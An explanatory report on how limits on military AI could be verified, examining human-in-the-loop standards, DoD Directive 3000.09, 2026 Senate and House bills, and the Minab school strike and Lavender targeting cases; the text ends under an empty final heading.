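# Verifying limits on military AI: human control, audits and permitted uses

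## What makes a limit on military AI verifiable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to aim weapons, sort intelligence, propose targets and, increasingly, draft paperwork. Their governments usually promise to limit this use, for example by having a person approve every strike or by not using the software to spy on their own citizens. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. A constraint is a promise that restricts how a force may build, approve or use an AI system. Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone judge whether the force is keeping that promise.

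The idea of verifiable limits comes from arms control, where states have spent decades working out how to check one another's missiles and chemical plants. How much of that work applies to military AI depends on the system being limited and the kind of limit.

### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The person who switched the weapon on cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when. The Phalanx gun on US Navy warships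 works this way when its crew puts it in automatic mode to shoot down incoming missiles. Most such weapons operate where civilians are absent, and nearly all have an operator watching who can stop them. Land mines also meet the definition, though they contain no AI. The ICRC worries that newer weapons, such as swarms and drones that circle until they find a target, will weaken the practices of keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians and under an operator's supervision.

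A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. One US example is Maven, which the Defense Department started in 2017. Maven finds and identifies objects in imagery and video in near real time, so that commands can locate things and analysts know where to look. This description comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Maven is one of many uses of AI in the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026.

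General-purpose models are the newest addition to military AI. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for 3 million military and civilian staff. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there around the start of September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. These models have no fixed military task, so the same software can tidy up a memo or summarise a file on a possible target.

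In practice the kinds overlap. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that Maven's users had been trying newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so a chatbot now works inside a targeting tool. But rules often cover only one kind. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, excludes systems that are not weapons, and the ICRC's paper excludes decision-support tools. A target list from Maven can therefore lead to a strike without falling under a rule about autonomous weapons.

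### Limits on design, procedure and use

A limit on design restricts what the machine can do. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A limit on procedure requires people to take certain steps before they act. In the United States, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A limit on use restricts where, against what and for what purpose a force employs the system. The ICRC wants a treaty with many limits of this kind, including caps on duration and area and a ban on use where civilians are present.

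Limits on design, procedures and use require different evidence. Testers can examine a design before anyone deploys it, but a software update may invalidate their results, and the directive calls for new testing after changes to how a system operates. Procedures leave signed and dated records. Limits on use are harder to verify because use leaves evidence only during operations, mostly on classified networks, and people can use the same unchanged model within its limits one day and outside them the next. Engineers can sometimes turn a limit on use into a limit on design, for example by building a weapon that will not fire outside a boundary set in its software. They cannot do that for a limit like "no mass surveillance", which depends on why an analyst wants the information.

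### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, applies whether or not a government has made promises about AI. Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time, so a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Planners and commanders must also take precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing suitable weapons and timing, and calling off the attack if the facts change. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, these duties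 fall on people, who remain legally responsible whatever the software recommended. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

Compliance with these rules is hard to verify. The ICRC holds that the definitions require judgement in context and are hard to reduce to a formula. If a ministry promises only that it will use AI "lawfully", an outside reviewer has nothing to count. A reviewer could check a narrower promise derived from the law, such as using a certain weapon only against warships and military radars, by comparing it with a list of what the weapon hit.

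### The four parts of a verifiable limit

A limit on military AI is verifiable when it has a standard stated in observable terms, evidence about whether the force meets that standard, a verifier with access to the evidence, and a consequence for a breach. Most of this follows from a report by a panel of government experts in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008). The panel concluded that detecting a breach depends on, among other things, the precision of the language, the means of monitoring and inspectors' access.

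Verification depends first on how the limit is defined. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC, lists clear definitions among the keys to success because vague ones make cheating easier. A complete ban is nearly always easier to check than a partial limit, because a single forbidden item is already a violation. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) offers a rule of thumb: inspectors should be able to check a rule if its drafters can state it in measurable properties of models, data and code. But a measurable rule can still miss the systems it was meant to cover. The paper suggests restricting military versions of the largest models by limiting the weapons data that goes into them, then concedes that small models may often be enough for narrow military jobs.

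Evidence about compliance has to arrive in time and be convincing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements which trained experts can check independently. They see no equivalent for AI, because methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. This is a serious problem for limits on design, especially a requirement that a model never behave in some harmful way, but much less of a problem for limits on procedure, where the verifier may only need to know who signed what and when.

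Inspectors need access to the evidence, since even a complete log is no use for verification if they cannot see it. They do not need to see everything. Treaty inspectors have long worked under "managed access", in which sensitive equipment is covered and they may enter only certain areas. Similarly, a reviewer of targeting software might see times and approvals but not the intelligence sources.

The list includes consequences because, if a finding changes nothing, the force has little reason to keep good logs and the verifier has little reason to read them. The UN panel also held that verification deters only where there are "clear and assured consequences". The consequence may be modest, such as a suspended authorisation, a cancelled contract or an uncomfortable hearing. One could still argue for leaving consequences off the list, because UNIDIR and VERTIC define verification as a process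 that ends in a judgement about compliance, and treat enforcement separately.

According to the handbook, complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary, and verification need only offer a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act. If a ministry has thousands of AI-assisted decisions to review, a random sample might be enough, provided that the reviewers choose it.

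### Words that sound similar

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking a system against its specification. They pair it with "validation", which means checking whether the system does what its users need in real conditions. Both help to check a limit on design, but they cannot show whether an officer later used a well-tested program on a kind of target that the rules exclude.

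Publishing a policy and disclosing that the department has 378 uses of AI are both forms of transparency, but readers can't tell from the number whether any of those uses stays within its limits. Verification can be confidential, and sometimes has to be, because ministries and companies will show an inspector things they would never publish.

People rely on trust where they cannot check. Friendly states need less verification than hostile ones, and a good record of verification can build trust over time. But such a record can also mislead. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may occasionally use the verification system to obtain a "clean bill of health".

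### Who does the checking

A verifier inside a defence ministry has the best access and the least independence. In the US review of autonomous weapons, for example, the reviewers are top defence officials who can see classified test results, but they belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Legislatures and suppliers have a less direct view of how a military uses AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, notice of waivers, and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress can also send in auditors. GAO reviewed how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI and found that the office in charge had trouble with collaboration and staffing. That audit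 examined the oversight process rather than any particular strike. A supplier can write limits into its contract, but it needs a way to find out what the customer does with the model, and the customer may not accept the limits. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's terms on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and began replacing the company's models.

Access is most limited, and the incentive to hide is strongest, when states verify each other's compliance. Each government would like to inspect the other's forces closely but must expect to allow the same in return. Treaty inspectors could tell some missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted. But two drones with identical hardware may differ only in a line of software that determines whether the operator has to confirm a target, and external sensors cannot detect that difference.

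### Working through one promise

The rule "no strike without human approval" can be read so loosely that every weapon satisfies it. As the ICRC notes, a human always makes the decision to launch, so an officer who launches an autonomous drone in the morning has, in a sense, approved whatever it hits in the afternoon. Even a weapon that the Pentagon classes as having a "human in the loop" may engage a group of targets that an operator has selected, so one approval can cover several strikes. To make the rule testable, a drafter has to break it into separate conditions, and those below are one way to do so.

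| Words | Observable condition | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| "strike" | Each weapon release counts separately and has its own entry in a log | The log, compared with the number of munitions missing from stock |
| "human" | The approver is a named officer with current training and authority | Login records and training files |
| "approval" | The officer accepts that particular target, after opening the imagery and the estimate of civilian harm; the approval lapses after a fixed time | Time-stamped records of what the officer opened and accepted |
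| "no ... without" | The weapon will not release unless it has received a valid approval, apart from exceptions written down in advance | Tests in which engineers try to fire without one |

Suppose a missile hits a vehicle at 14:02. If the log shows an approval for that vehicle at 14:05, or an approval at 13:58 for a different one, the force has broken the rule, and a reviewer can establish this without knowing what anyone was thinking. Comparing the log with the stock of munitions is meant to catch strikes that were never logged.

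The conditions also let reviewers examine the speed of decisions. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, described software that would give commanders new options almost immediately. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a log shows two seconds between the proposal and the approval, a reviewer has reason to ask whether the officer thought about the decision, although the short interval does not prove that the officer didn't.

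On its own, the sentence contains only one of the four parts, a standard, and doesn't state it in observable terms. It doesn't require anyone to keep a record, specify who may read one, or set a penalty for a breach. Writing out the conditions makes the standard observable and shows where the evidence should be. The ministry would still have to keep the logs, open them to someone outside the chain of command, and decide in advance what happens to a unit whose approvals do not match its strikes.

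## What defence policies mean by human control

Most governments promise something looser than human approval of every strike, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases sound alike but permit different things, and they are easiest to tell apart by working out what a military would have to do to violate each one.

### In, on and out of the loop

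The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

A single strike without a matching approval breaks an in-the-loop rule. Breaches of an on-the-loop rule are harder to find, because a well-supervised engagement and an unsupervised one can both leave a record with no stop command. A reviewer would have to establish that an operator was at the console, could see what the weapon was about to hit and had time to react. "Out of the loop" describes an absence of control, so policies mention it as something to avoid.

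The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons (whose operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable) and semi-autonomous weapons, rather than classifying weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not every tank of a given model. For example, an officer who fires missiles at the six tanks beside a bridge is using them semi-autonomously, but an order to hit any tank of that model in the valley requires an autonomous weapon.

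Some missiles fly to an area and then look for their target with their own seeker. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile no longer fits the definition if a crew fires it down a busy road without that care. Because the classification depends on how the crew uses the missile, an inspector could not determine it by taking the missile apart.

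### The American standard

Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. On that reading, a commander can study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then leave it to operate autonomously.

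It is hard to say what would breach this sentence. It covers what a design allows, so an officer who carelessly launches a well-designed weapon has not broken it (a separate rule requires "appropriate care"). A designer might break it by building a weapon whose commander had no way to know or set where it would operate. Even then, the officials who approved the weapon would have to rule that they had been wrong to do so, because they also decide what is appropriate.

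The rules around that sentence are firmer. One is the limit on time and area. If a commander sets a munition to search for 30 minutes and it strikes something after 40, the strike breaks the rule, and the timing alone is enough to show it. The operator's display must also make clear which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. Commanders must get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it.

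Several kinds of system fall outside the directive altogether:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions, and munitions that the operator steers by laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- anything that is not a weapon system

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend, since an unguided bomb does not select targets. The exclusion for mines is stranger, because mines attack without further human input. The exclusion for cyber capabilities has no exception for lethal effects, so a program that chose and disabled a hospital's power supply on its own would be subject to the law of armed conflict but not to the human-judgment rule.

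The directive also exempts some weapons from its senior review, though the human-judgment rule still applies to them. These include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones. The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a sentry gun that selects people as targets would need the review. The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon outright.

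A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. The 2023 wording stands until the department publishes a new version. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the online law journal Just Security, argued for keeping the categories and tightening them. Its main example is a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. If they may, the "specific target group" expands to include any nearby tank that might have belonged to the original formation.

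The article also recommends that the revision cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive regulates the weapon system, but in a network of drones and planning software, the target may be chosen outside that system.

### Meaningful human control and the other formulas

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group began promoting the phrase in 2013 and had broken the concept into parts by 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the weapon, the purpose of the attack and the surroundings. A person must exercise judgement in good time and be able to intervene, and somebody must be accountable afterwards.

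The ICRC approaches human control through practical measures. Its 2020 study with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sorted these into limits on the weapon (what it may target, for how long and over what area), limits on the environment (such as keeping civilians out) and arrangements for supervision. A force can make up for weak supervision with tight limits on the weapon, and vice versa.

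A commander who switches on a weapon without knowing what sensor readings will trigger it has broken the requirement for information. Leaving a weapon running for a week probably breaks the requirement for timely judgement, because the facts behind the decision will be out of date. Campaigners and states have not agreed, though, on how old a judgement may be, so a reviewer might be able to show that the weapon ran for a week but not that this was too long.

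Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Almost every weapon has limits set by a person, so only a machine that found, chose and attacked targets without any such limits would clearly breach the standard. In less extreme cases, compliance depends on what involvement suits the context, which the ministry itself decides.

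NATO's six principles of responsible use, from 2021, cover all military AI, including software that doesn't control weapons. The principle closest to human control is "governability", which requires appropriate human-machine interaction, the ability to detect unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. An engineer can at least test whether a system can be switched off, but the principle does not specify how quickly this must happen.

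China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task and cannot be terminated once it starts. It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, which seems the natural reading, a developer can escape the category by adding a recall command. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the criteria may forbid nothing new. The paper sets a stricter test for "acceptable" weapons, which humans must be able to suspend at any time. Many ordinary homing missiles fail that test but are also far from meeting the definition of "unacceptable".

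### Four test cases

**A ship's close-in gun.** The Phalanx gun in automatic mode fails a strict in-the-loop rule because nobody approves each burst. It can satisfy an on-the-loop rule, but the operator has little time to spot a mistake, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. The important human decision comes earlier, when an officer turns on automatic mode. The directive accepts this arrangement and exempts such guns from senior review because an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship against equipment. Advocates of meaningful human control can usually accept it too, given the narrow target profile, the open sea and a recent decision by someone who knows the situation. Leaving the gun in automatic mode with nobody at the console, or with a friendly aircraft approaching, would be a breach. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026),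 a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems can also engage without a person firing each shot.

A **loitering munition** circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, seeks out enemy radars and is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. A type of radar is not a specific target group, so a US force would need the senior review to use a Harpy this way. Whether a person has meaningful control depends on the mission. A person has more control when the Harpy spends ten minutes over a known air-defence battery than when it spends six hours over a province where a radar may have moved next to a hospital. The British formula might allow both missions, since somebody set the limits each time. China's criteria would apply to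 neither, because a weapon that attacks only radars is not one that kills regardless of target.

Outsiders may not be able to tell how a force used such a weapon. A 2021 UN report described fighters in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating troops without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Anduril's Altius drone can fly an entire attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision. Observers would have to see the settings and the orders to know which category a particular flight belonged to.

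Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a target the operator had selected even after the radio link failed. The directive classes this as semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the target and the directive expressly allows a weapon to guide itself through the final approach. The drone also satisfies an in-the-loop rule. It fails an on-the-loop rule as soon as the link is lost, since the operator can no longer call off the attack if a child walks up to the target. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without contact. Losing contact for the last three seconds makes little practical difference, but losing it for ten minutes can make the original approval meaningless.

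If the drone loses the chosen truck and switches to another, the machine rather than a person has clearly selected the target. Proving that would take a record of what the drone was tracking, but no data comes back over a dead link, and the exploding warhead probably destroys whatever is stored on board.

The directive does not cover target-list generators, which only propose targets. Their operators can meet an in-the-loop rule by approving each listed person or building. Meaningful human control also requires that operators have accurate information and time to use it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) doubts that control is meaningful when operators approve the final list without looking at the data and assumptions behind it.

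In a sworn declaration of June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Iran. That is an average of about one target every three minutes, although many officers may have shared the work. NATO's governability principle covers the generator, but being able to switch it off helps little when the likely failure is a plausible wrong answer that people accept too readily.

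The four cases show that the general label is a poor guide to which systems worry people. Few people worry about the ship's gun, although nobody approves each shot. Many more worry about the list generator, even though a person may approve every target.

### Whether a flexible standard can be checked

American officials have defended their standard as deliberately loose. In a 2016 statement to the UN, as Just Security recounts, the US mission argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. For example, requiring approval for each shot from a ship's gun would leave the crew defenceless, but a rule loose enough for that gun would be reckless for a drone over a city. US diplomats have also argued that autonomy can help a weapon do what its commander intends, as when a homing missile hits a tank that an unguided shell would have missed.

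Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control, thinks "judgment" is too weak a word because a person can exercise judgment without having the power to act on it, for example by stopping the weapon. The word "appropriate" is a larger problem for verification. The department chooses the level of judgment, decides whether that level was appropriate and keeps the evidence, so an outside reviewer has nothing to compare its conduct with. Americans for Responsible Innovation also said in a June 2026 letter to the armed services committees that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

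Defenders of the American phrase can reply that "meaningful" is no more precise, and Just Security calls the two terms equally ambiguous. It compared the military AI bills that senators introduced in 2026 and found that nearly all of them require some form of human control, but none fully defines meaningful human control. The bills also don't specify how much time and information an operator needs. Campaigners have a list of components, which gives a reviewer a starting point, but the list has no thresholds, so the hardest cases remain a matter of opinion.

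The argument for flexibility shows that one level of human judgment cannot suit every weapon, but a policy could still specify the level for a particular weapon. For the ship's gun, a navy could write a rule that the crew may use automatic mode only after a warning of incoming missiles and with a trained officer at the console, and that someone must renew the decision at least once an hour. A reviewer could then compare the gun's log with that rule. Officials might object that an enemy could exploit such details, but an inspector with a security clearance could read them in secret. People would still disagree about whether an hour was too long, but a legislature could debate that as a question of policy.

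### The Senate's attempt to spell it out

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requirements for human judgment in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

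The term "ultimate human responsibility" came from Senator Mark Kelly. Small Wars Journal (2026) described his measure as codifying the Pentagon's 2023 policy. His original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the term as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That means understanding the context in which the weapon operates, being able to supervise it and end its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law. The bill also lists design requirements, and the committee adopted a very similar list.

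| Requirement | Qualifier in Kelly's bill | How a reviewer might find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon during the mission | "when appropriate given system design" | Nobody had a live display of what the weapon was doing |
| Commanders or operators can intervene or terminate | "when appropriate given system design" | The weapon ignored a stop command in a test |
| Manual control is available if an enemy jams or spoofs the system | "when appropriate given system design" | Testers jam the weapon and nobody can take over |
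| Operators get enough information on its status and decision logic | "sufficient" to understand and oversee it | Trained operators cannot predict its next action |
| The system keeps records of target data, decision logic and operator actions | "sufficient" for review after an engagement | A strike has no usable record |

This improves on "appropriate" because an engineer can test for a stop command and an auditor can ask for a record. The records rule would also apply to "artificial intelligence capability", which could cover the target-list generator that the directive leaves out.

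Every item in Kelly's list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and three also depend on the system's design. If the committee kept these words, a developer could weaken the requirement by choosing a design that cannot meet it. For example, a manufacturer could build a munition without a radio link and argue that supervision was never appropriate for that design. The drone that keeps its lock would probably comply for the same reason.

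Most of the committee's text followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill divides autonomous weapons into two levels by how dangerous they are. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. These levels do not define "appropriate levels of human judgment," and the section that creates them does not specify what a person must do at Level 2 that they can skip at Level 1.

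Other AI systems reach Level 2 if they use protected personal data or if a failure would severely affect the mission. A target-list generator might reach Level 2 on the second ground, though that test does not mention civilians, who could be killed if the list is wrong. The generator might also be exempt from review altogether, because the bill's exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems".

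Another exception in the Coons-Reed bill covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could exempt one after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is sensible if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes, and it gives Congress an unusually direct check. But the bill's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply to the exempted weapon, so a reviewer would still have to interpret that undefined phrase. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports the same ban in the committee's draft.

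### What became of the Senate text

The full Senate did not take up the committee's bill in July. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to begin considering it failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against. The House passed its own version on 22 July.

By contrast, the House draft had included updates to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies but no stronger requirements for human control, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. However, House members addressed target lists more directly than the directive does. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* described a House markup plan to make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports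 or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed. In that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the title on research has two narrower provisions on autonomy. One concerns "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels, and the other calls for a plan and report on drone-centred formations and autonomous capabilities.

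These headings do not show whether the Senate's requirements for supervision, termination and records survived, because Coons and Reed wrote their framework as a new section 4577 in the acquisition part of US defence law, and defence bills usually deal with acquisition policy in a later title. If the negotiators dropped the framework, the human-judgment standard stays in a directive that the Pentagon can change on its own, as long as it tells Congress.

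## Whether human approval of a strike is real

Military officials often point to the approval step as proof that people control AI-assisted strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 US air campaign against Iran, has said that humans make the final strike decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Congress has had little means of checking this. NOTUS reported in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that one member of the Armed Services Committee was confident a human was in the loop, but that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI in the strikes.

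The argument runs: a person approves each strike, so a person controls the strike. It needs four premises:

1. The person has the information needed to tell a good target from a bad one.
2. The person has time to use that information.
3. The person can reach a judgement independently of the machine's recommendation.
4. The person is free to refuse.

An officer's approval can leave the same log entry, "approved" with a name and a time, whether the officer met all four conditions or none. A reviewer needs other evidence to tell which conditions the officer met.

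### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

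The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was once part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported, and by 2026 the school had its own website. US records still labelled the site as a Guard facility. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes years earlier and written a note. The note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

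An officer could have studied such a file for an hour and approved it in good faith. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

What part AI played is less clear. Senior officials have confirmed that the Pentagon relied on Maven, its targeting software, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported. For the school itself, the public has only the accounts of unnamed sources:

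- People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in those recommendations.
- Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed their account.
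- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame but thought human error more likely. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a record, the software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. If CNN's sources are right, the staff accepted the platform's recommendation but dismissed its warning, so simple over-trust in the machine does not explain the failure.

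None of this is an official finding. AP (2026) noted on 2 July that there was still no final accounting, although the military had evidence almost immediately. Investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. By 23 October the Pentagon had published nothing, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials wanted to wait until after the midterm elections. Retired general David Petraeus said that day he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but nobody outside the inquiry can say who that person was, what the screen showed or how long the decision took.

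In July three House members introduced a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This might not have saved the school, because the outdated record was arguably a non-AI source and would have confirmed the target. A rule aimed at this kind of failure would have to require recent evidence from outside the database that held the record, such as a satellite image from the past month.

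### Seconds per target

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. They did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024). Common Dreams quoted another source who described verifying a target for "just a few seconds".

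An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name reviews 180 an hour, and at a 10% error rate about 18 of those are wrong. The reported check, confirming that the target is male, would catch very few of these errors. Some of the people Lavender wrongly flagged had only a loose connection to militant groups, and confirming their sex would not reveal the mistake. Five minutes per name would help only if the officer used the time to examine the underlying intelligence.

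The Israeli military denies the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the published figures "baseless in fact". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, quotes these replies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites later Washington Post reporting and says the claim about decisions in seconds was "likely incorrect". It also says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

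Time-stamped records of each review could settle much of this dispute, if they exist and an independent investigator could read them. The Cove's article argues that even on the Israeli military's own account, its procedures were documented too poorly to withstand independent review.

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it could process before Maven, according to Just Security. That is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole staff, though they may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else.

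Militaries adopt these systems partly to need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues recount that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of the saved work was surely clerical. But Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. It linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

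Speed was also the subject of the September 2026 hearing in Washington. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reported that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions. The list includes no Pentagon official, so the hearing was unlikely to show how long the reviewers in the Iran campaign actually took.

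### Judging independently of the machine

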